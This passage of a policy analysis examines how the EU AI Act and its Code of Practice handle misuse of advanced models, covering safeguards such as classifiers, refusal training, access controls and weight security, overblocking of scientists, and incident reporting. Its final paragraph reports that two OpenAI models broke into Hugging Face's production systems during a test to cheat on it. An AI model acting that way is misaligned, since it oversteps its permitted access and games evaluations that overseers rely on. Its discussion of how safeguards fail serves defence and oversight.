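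Legislators dealt with abusive images through a separate prohibition rather than through the definition of systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus added the prohibition to Article 5 of the Act and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, the prohibition bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider may still offer a system capable of this if it has adequate technical safeguards. Radel-Cormann (2026) notes in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the prohibition covers using such a system as well as selling it. The ban applies whether or not the underlying model is among the most advanced, which matters because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, ordinary image models have long been good enough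 to make fake nudes.

### Three sources of gaps

The Act does not cover people who use AI systems for personal, non-professional purposes. The Elcano Royal Institute sees why legislators excluded them, since the crimes were already illegal and checking what individuals do with AI at home would require mass surveillance. It still considers the gap serious because AI makes crimes easier to commit and the prospect of prosecution is a weak deterrent. The exclusion matters most for rules that bind users directly. For example, someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home may fall outside the new prohibition, though criminal law would still apply.

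The systemic-risk duties bind the provider whatever the user's status. The Code defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", with no exception for private individuals. A provider therefore also has to consider attacks by a private individual acting alone.

The Elcano Royal Institute's other concern is that companies can interpret the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to suit themselves. It cites OpenAI's argument in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was misuse or unforeseeable use and so not the company's responsibility. The review applies the phrase to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the definition of systemic risk refers to reasonably foreseeable negative *effects*. This helps regulators a little, because a provider has to foresee that its model could endanger public security, but not who will do what. Given the Boko Haram interviews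 and the companies' own reports on extortion, it would be hard to call such effects unforeseeable.

This phrase remains somewhat vague, as do other parts of the rules. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a legal commentary on the rules, argues that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Carey (2025) goes further in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, the provider makes the first judgement and the AI Office can challenge it.

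Some specialised models may fall outside the rules because they are not general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that the American company EvolutionaryScale trained on proteins. A user supplies part of the information about a protein and the model predicts the rest, which helps scientists design new proteins. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four easier. They call these ratings subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

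However dangerous a model is, the Commission can designate it as having systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model. The Act leaves room to argue that ESM3 qualifies. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The designation criteria in Annex XIII also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video, while ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also exclude models built specifically to simulate physical systems.

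Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "general" more broadly and designate ESM3, or it could drop the language criterion from its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act to cover dangerous models even if they are not general-purpose, or the EU could add such models to its export controls. Revising the guidelines would be easy, since they are not binding and the Commission can change them alone. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines, with entries up to July 2026, and includes no newer ones on general-purpose models.

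Dropping the language criterion might not be enough. Qureshi and colleagues report that even the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the developers' paper gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Training the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on ESM3's 771 billion tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, well short of 10²³. The revised guidelines could therefore cover the large version, which users reach through an online service with safety filters, but miss the small one, which anyone can download.

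### Should the Code name conventional terrorism?

Several writers on terrorism want regulators and companies to treat it as a risk in its own right. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares the main government and company frameworks and finds that none of those that bind or guide model developers has a separate category for terrorism. Heath's summary of the Code refers to "CBRNE", where the E stands for high-yield explosives, but Appendix 1.4 has no explosives category. The lack of a terrorism category matters more in the EU than elsewhere, because the AI Office is the only body in Heath's comparison with real enforcement power over model providers. Heath recommends regular testing focused on terrorism, a shared system for intelligence on how terrorists use AI, and specialist units in bodies such as the AI Office.

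Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that companies should weigh how likely an attack is as well as how bad it could be. Brobst compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the far less deadly 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning, which AI can supply. Juelich similarly told the Washington Examiner that governments and companies should focus on the "operational middle ground", where AI already helps armed groups with routine problems.

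Brobst's comparison shows that better information can make a bomb deadlier. The Oklahoma City bombers, however, learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. In Brobst's other main example, militants use AI to translate the manual for a captured machine gun, which older models already do well. Both dangers are real, but the legal difficulty is that neither is clearly specific to the most advanced models.

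One reply to these proposals is that criminal law already applies. EU countries must punish terrorist offences, including receiving training for terrorism, whether or not the offender used AI. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes the Act's patchy coverage partly to legislators seeing no reason to regulate again what was already a crime. But the Code names biological weapons and ransomware, which are also illegal. The systemic-risk rules are supposed to make AI models less useful to attackers before they act, whereas criminal law usually punishes attackers afterwards.

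The stronger argument against a longer list is that it would draw attention away from the worst harms. Each named risk requires its own scenarios, expert testers and, in most cases, outside evaluators, and under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about five to 15 providers. Heath notes that some terrorism scholars think terrorists' use of AI is still experimental and that others have overstated the threat, but he disagrees with them.

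The two sides cannot settle this by comparing expected deaths, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model would lead to two extra bombings a year in Europe, each killing 20 people, and also add a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million. The expected deaths are 40 a year from the bombings and 100 from the epidemic. If the chance of the epidemic is instead 1 in 50,000, its expected toll falls to 20, half that of the bombings. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart. The possible scale of an epidemic is a good reason to keep CBRN as the top priority, but it doesn't justify leaving conventional attacks untested.

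Adding terrorism to Appendix 1.4 would not remove the difficulty with "specific", because the Code explains how to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend the Act's definition. A narrower entry would be easier to defend, such as one limited to help with mass-casualty attacks that older models cannot give. The AI Office could also leave the list unchanged and send signatories the evidence on conventional attacks, since they must take into account relevant information from the Office when they search for further risks. It could then press each provider to compare its newest model with older ones.

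## What must a provider do to keep its model from helping an attacker?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out steps that a signatory completes before it releases a model and repeats while people are using it. The example here is the novice who wants help with a dangerous pathogen, a risk that no signatory can leave out. Suppose a company is about to release a new model that is very good at biology.

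### Setting the limit before release

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework for all its models. The Framework describes how the company assesses risks, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Under the European Commission's Code, the company must finalize the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a new model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

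The company then writes scenarios describing how the model could contribute to an attack. A scenario for the novice would cover what this person knows and can buy, the stages of the work, and what the model might add at each stage. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and this choice affects the later test results. Testers must be at least as good at getting help from the model as the attackers in the scenario, so a company that imagines only unskilled attackers can run weaker tests.

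To estimate the risk, the company combines its test results with outside information, including what other tools can already do. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

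The company compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a tier begins where novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless practice task as novices with only the internet. With a margin of 0.5, the company has to act when they complete 1.5 times as many. If a trial finds that they complete 1.7 times as many, the company treats the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

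A company may still release a model that reaches a tier, but it must add the safeguards its Framework lists for that tier and then assess the risk again. A sample framework by the evaluation group METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, follows the same order and puts the decision on acceptable risk before the safeguards.

### Safeguards inside the model

The Code gives examples of safeguards but prescribes none. It requires the safeguards a provider chooses to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning that they must hold up when someone tries to defeat them. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in August 2026, surveys what developers do against CBRN and cyber misuse by non-state actors. It groups current practice into five kinds of intervention. Two change the model (filtering the training data and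 further training afterwards), two apply during use (monitoring and access control), and the fifth is testing before release, which helps the developer decide on the other four.

Filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training text. A program scans the documents for certain topics, such as ways of making a pathogen more harmful, and discards those that match. A model trained without this material can reveal much less of it, however cleverly someone asks. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarises a study of this method by researchers at EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that simple filtering kept out much of the dangerous knowledge without noticeably harming unrelated abilities.

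The same study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in the conversation, for example from a web search. Filtering is therefore most useful against a novice who doesn't know what to look for. It may also work less well on larger models, which can infer more from harmless textbooks.

Filtering is also hard to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such methods powerful but warns that experiments with them are expensive, error-prone and slow. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter after months of training can't easily start again. More precise filters may reduce the damage to legitimate biology. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, reports that removing individual words and word fragments works better than removing whole documents.

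Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) lists several difficulties with this. Dangerous abilities are hard to define and hard to trace to particular training examples, and removing them can damage other abilities. Many methods also hide the knowledge without erasing it.

Refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves its knowledge in place. Developers train the model on many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, and reward it for declining similar ones. This costs much less than retraining and stops many people who ask directly. But the model has to detect harm from the wording of a request, which an attacker can choose. The former Boko Haram members who called refusals manageable were describing this weakness. Refusal training also can't solve the problem of dual use, because the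 same answer can serve a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and the model usually can't distinguish between them.

### Safeguards around the model

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks whether users' messages or the main model's replies fall into a forbidden area. The provider can update it in days without retraining the main model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They look for requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the system either refuses it or passes it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

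Passing a flagged request to an older model fits the legal definition of systemic risk fairly well. A novice who triggers the classifier gets only the help that Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, so the new model adds no danger. This works only if the older model is safe enough and the classifier catches the request.

Classifiers miss some attackers and flag some harmless users, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that people hold ten million conversations about biology in a month, that ten of these involve someone planning an attack, and that the classifier catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine conversations with planners and about 100,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but attackers are certainly rare, so nearly everyone a classifier flags will be harmless. A provider can reasonably divert a flagged question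 to a weaker model, but not treat everyone who triggers the classifier as a suspect.

Account monitoring looks for patterns in a user's activity over time. A question about growing cells means little by itself, but it may mean more after weeks of questions about avoiding attention. Monitoring requires the provider to keep records. According to *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*, Anthropic stores conversations with its most capable models for 30 days and does not use them for training. A patient attacker could spread the work over more than 30 days, and many businesses dislike having their conversations stored at all.

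Providers have caught people this way. In September 2026 Anthropic reported several cases of researchers trying to use its models for potentially dangerous biological work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity in each case. But a company can report only the attempts it notices, so its reports don't show how many people it missed.

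A provider can use access controls to limit who may use which abilities. It might require proof of identity, a university or company affiliation, or a description of the intended work, and then switch off some safeguards for people who qualify. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* favours this approach because it gives the provider information that the request lacks. Identity checks also make it harder for someone with a banned account to open another. Access controls fail if an attacker borrows or steals a trusted person's account. They also fail if the attacker is a trusted person, and a trained scientist with bad intentions may easily pass a check of laboratory credentials that a novice working alone would find hard to pass.

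These measures work better together. Suppose refusal training fails in 2% of attempts and the classifier misses 5% of what gets through. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). A person who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If monitoring leads to a ban after 20 attempts and identity checks prevent the person from opening new accounts, the chance falls to about 2%. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because wording that gets past refusal training may also get past the classifier.

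Real figures of this kind are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, says in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that best practice is still evolving. The web version of that report describes early attempts to combine tests of several safeguards into one estimate of the remaining risk. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also recommends measures in society at large, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers order. This would hinder a novice whichever model gave the advice.

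### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied mainly on access control when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the company was worried about hacking rather than biology. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited the model to about 200 organisations, including the US government, under a programme called Glasswing. These organisations could use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar.

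Less than three months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company offered a public version after considering all existing safeguards insufficient.

Anthropic made the new safeguards very broad rather than especially precise. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that the company tuned its filters to block too much and argued that only such caution could justify a wider release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier, instead of holding the model back, so that people could use the model while research on a narrower classifier continued.

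Within days, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national-security grounds, and by 13 June the company had halted both new models, according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Some early testers kept Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off. Two weeks later, the company received clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). Anthropic later announced in a notice on its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that both models were available again.

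EU law had no visible part in either the restriction or the release. The only legal order known to have changed who could use the models came from the US government. Article 55 already applied, and Anthropic had signed the Code, which gives limiting access to "vetted users" as an example of a safeguard, so the April restriction was consistent with the Code. But Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, American companies had held models back before the Code existed, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August. The Code may have influenced Anthropic's internal procedures, which outsiders can't see.

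ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, which Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) contrasts with selected partners' earlier access. By then, Article 92 of the Act allowed the Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it. However, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic and mentions no legal demand.

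Anthropic has since made tiered access a regular part of its releases. Its September post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), describes the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is only for members of trusted access programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The novice in the biological scenario would therefore get Fable, while a virologist could apply for Mythos.

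### Keeping the weights from thieves

Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks all run on the provider's own computers, so someone with a copy of the weights avoids them all. The copy still refuses harmful requests at first, but its holder can train that behaviour away. Of the safeguards described so far, only filtered training data still gives much protection. Our novice is unlikely to break into an AI company, so the greater danger is that a skilled thief publishes or sells the model, which thousands of novices can then use.

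The Code therefore treats securing the weights as part of controlling systemic risk. A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, such as a dishonest employee, and the professional hackers whom the Code's glossary calls "non-state external threats". The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are.

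Under the measures listed in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the company keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypts stored copies, and limits how many people can access the weights. It also checks the backgrounds of staff with access and hires people to try to break in. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must explain the substitution to the AI Office.

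One of the measures is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows theft because the model weights are so large. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying them over a connection that carries ten million bits a second takes about nine days. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one million bits a second, copying takes about three months, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The limit does not slow a thief who can carry out a storage device, which is one reason the list also covers physical access to data centres.

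This protection has two limits. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more than the €1 million that the glossary assumes for such hackers, and a provider that does not expect such services to attack might leave them out of its goal. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but the exemption is based on general capability, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in biology.

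### Scientists whom the safeguards refuse

Broad safeguards mostly inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5 would hand over to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could vary widely between users. An average of 3% could mean that most people trigger the safeguard in 2% of their sessions, while the one user in a hundred who works on viruses triggers it every time. An Anthropic help page confirms that the burden is uneven, since the classifiers divert "a large fraction" of dual-use biology questions, such as those about virology.

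*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the arrangement. It argues that users were never going to get the unrestricted model, so the realistic alternative was using the older model, Opus, for everything. Compared with that, a virologist who gets Opus for every biology question loses nothing and gains Fable for all other questions.

The argument is persuasive for the first weeks after a release, but it gets weaker if the broad filter stays for a year while researchers in other fields work with much better tools. Excessive blocking often most affects the people who would develop a vaccine or detect an outbreak, so it harms safety as well as convenience. Some of them will turn to models with fewer safeguards, where no provider is watching for the rare attacker.

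Vetted access solves only part of the problem, because a student, a small company or a laboratory in a poor country may find it much harder to prove their identity than a professor at a well-known university would. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection as well, warning that a government could use the same filters and training methods to suppress facts it dislikes. That gives providers a reason to publish which subjects they restrict, even if they keep the details of the classifier secret.

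The Code deals with wrongful refusals only in its recitals, which encourage methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It sets no limit on how many legitimate requests a provider may refuse and does not specifically require providers to count these refusals, but it does require them to report deaths and serious cyberattacks within days. A provider therefore faces less regulatory risk if it blocks too much than if it blocks too little. Pressure to block less comes mainly from customers, and Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to their complaints about safeguards.

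### Release, report and reassessment

Once the safeguards are in place, the company assesses the novice scenario again. Under the Code it may go ahead only if it judges each risk, and all of them together, to be acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add further safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company can also release the model to a small group first and expand access as it learns how people use it.

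The provider records its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. For biological misuse, the report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out as much of the model's capability as they can. It must describe the limitations of each safeguard and include at least five random samples from every relevant test, so that officials can read the model's answers as well as its scores. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, such as the discovery of a reliable way past its biology classifier.

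If such a condition occurs, the company must update the report. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, even if it involved a competitor's similar model. For its most capable models, a company generally reports again at least every six months. If it decides to change a model in a way that undermines the original case, for example by giving the model new tools, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

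The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive details. An outside biologist who wants to know why a company considered its model safe enough will often have to rely on that summary.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The most serious objection to this procedure is that each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally capable models could set different limits and both comply with the Code. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to accept more risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on providers.

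CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers set their own risk limit but stresses that they must set it in advance. A company that has written down its limit can't quietly raise it when a profitable model turns out to be too dangerous. It can still raise the limit, because the Code lets it change its Framework as long as it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office.

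A further reply is that the regulator, subject to the courts, decides whether a provider has complied. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can find a signatory's acceptance criteria too lax and conclude that the signatory has failed to mitigate the risk. The Commission can then fine the provider, order it to reduce the risk or have the model withdrawn. Britain has no equivalent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that UK regulation lacks a power to stop dangerous models, statutory access to models and a definition of acceptable risk.

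The AI Office's power to reject a provider's criteria is weaker in practice because its review can come after the model is released. A provider must deliver its Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version first and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. It does not need approval to release the model. If officials take two months to find a flaw in the biology assessment, the public will have been using the model for that long. In August the AI Office requested information, which is a milder step than rejecting a provider's criteria.

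The regulator also has no published standard of its own for acceptable risk. It can fairly easily reject a report that omits the novice scenario or relies on poor tests, because the Code describes what a proper assessment contains. The regulator would find it much harder to reject a competent assessment only because the remaining risk is too high, since the company could ask what level would have been acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code defines one. The AI Office could partly fill this gap without setting a single number for all risks. For example, it could publish how much a model would have to raise novices' success rate in a controlled trial before the Office would question its release.

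## What must a provider do when it finds an attacker among its users?

Suppose a provider's monitoring flags a user who has spent three weeks asking about crowds at a railway station and how to hurt people there. A staff member reads the conversations and thinks the user may be planning an attack. The provider can refuse further help, close the account, warn other providers, call the police or report to the AI Office. The systemic-risk rules explicitly require only the report to the AI Office, and usually only after someone has been hurt.

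### Refusing and banning

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't mention refusals or bans. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives refusal training as one example of a safeguard. Its examples do not include closing accounts, though it suggests that providers collect information about users who break a model's terms. A provider that knowingly let attackers carry on would struggle to argue that it had kept the risk acceptable. Providers are therefore expected to respond in some way, but they can choose how.

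A ban ends the help from that account, whereas a user can keep trying after a refusal. But a ban also warns the user that the provider has noticed, and it stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. Police already investigating a plot may prefer the account to stay open.

### Telling other providers

The AI Act does not require a provider to warn its competitors about a dangerous user. A recital in the Code says that cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information about systemic risk, but recitals create no commitments, and this one mainly concerns companies that license, modify or build on the model. The leading developers can exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) point out in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that the Forum does not focus on terrorism.

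EU data protection law also limits what a provider can pass on. The provider needs a legal basis for giving a competitor personal data about a user, and a mistaken suspicion of violence is especially damaging. The provider can much more easily describe an attack method without naming anyone.

### Telling the police

Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a provider to call the police. The "national competent authorities" that may receive incident reports under the Act are regulators.

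Laws other than the systemic-risk rules may require a provider to report an attacker to the authorities. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, even if the threat isn't imminent. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Some national reporting duties apply to anyone. In Germany, a person who has credible information about a planned murder and fails to report it in time can go to prison.

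In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for possible violent activity, and human reviewers examined the account. The company banned the user but did not tell the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the user, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide.

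*OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) reports, citing Canadian court filings, that some OpenAI employees recommended alerting the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a web page by the American plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account. It also quotes the company's threshold at the time, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

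OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June. The company had since brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts and loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case to the police. O'Leary said the company would refer the June account if it found it today.

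The letter also revealed that the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave that account to the police. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so the looser criteria may have existed before the attack. If they did, OpenAI might have caught the case by reviewing its old bans.

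These changes are promises that the company can withdraw. OpenAI also promised the Canadian government direct contacts with the police and better detection of returning users. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, replied that the law should impose enforceable duties to close the gap between such commitments and their implementation.

The main issue in the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded five, is what ChatGPT told the suspect, rather than what OpenAI did with a warning, as in the Canadian case. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says that the suspect asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI told Bond that the model had given factual answers that anyone could find online, and that the company was not responsible. After the shooting, OpenAI identified an account linked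 to the suspect and gave the information to the police. Bond could not establish whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the account before the shooting.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Florida law treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting possible crimes to the police, including every version since March 2024. Those documents could show whether the company followed its own rules. Proving that it aided a murder would be much harder, since that charge normally requires intent.

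Uthmeier also wanted a new law to punish companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes", Espy (2026) reported in September in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. Later that month, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing its models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request is part of a civil case that the state filed on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). A victim's widow is also suing OpenAI, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the dispute over whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the company.

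### Reporting to the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act's definition, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
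- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition does not depend on whether the harm is a systemic risk, so a shooting can count as well as a bombing.

The Act says only that providers must report "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for the initial report and adds serious cybersecurity breaches as a category of their own:

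| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. If police find a dead attacker's chat history a month after a bombing and the provider hears of it a month later, the provider has ten days from then. It can't simply wait to be told, because signatories must also check sources such as police reports, news and social media for incidents.

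Under the Code, a provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between its model and the harm, even an indirect one, and it does not need proof. If the Florida shooting had happened in France, OpenAI might still have argued that its model did not lead to the deaths because the attacker could have found the same answers with a search engine. That argument is about uplift, but the Code's test is causation, and a model can be part of the chain of events even if something else could have taken its place. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on incident reports for high-risk systems, but the draft expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models.

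The initial report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and what the provider has done or recommends. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to file a final report. By then it must explain which of the user's inputs and the model's outputs contributed to the incident and whether any safeguard failed. This can be difficult if the provider has already deleted the conversation.

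The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the template's fields follow the Code's list. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, expresses surprise that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. It also questions whether the Commission's assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to read "reasonable likelihood" narrowly.

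### Plots that nobody has to report

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. According to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an article from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning. If this happened in Brussels, the provider would probably not have to report it as a serious incident, because nobody had been hurt.

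The Code calls such a case a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline. A provider mentions them in an incident report if they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen. It must also update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. But a provider that bans a user who was planning a bombing will probably conclude that its safeguards worked, so that case looks stronger and the provider has no reason to update the report.

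A banned user's earlier activity can also go unreported if the user moves to a competitor. Suppose provider A bans someone after two months of questions about explosives, and the person finishes the plan with provider B's model and kills three people. Provider B must report if it discovers its model's role. Provider A may also have to report, since its earlier answers could have contributed indirectly, but only if it connects the attack with an account it closed long before. OpenAI made that connection in the Canadian case after the attacker's name became public. This could be harder in Europe, where police and newspapers often withhold suspects' names, or if the user registered under a false name.

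The AI Office is thus more likely to hear about attacks that succeed than about attempts that fail. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-collisions because they would learn too slowly from crashes alone. The AI Office could similarly ask signatories to report regularly how many accounts they have banned for planning violence, with a short description of each method and no names. These reports would show which safeguards attackers were testing before an attack succeeded.

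### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting channel, although no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI confirmed that during a test, two of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. The news came days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

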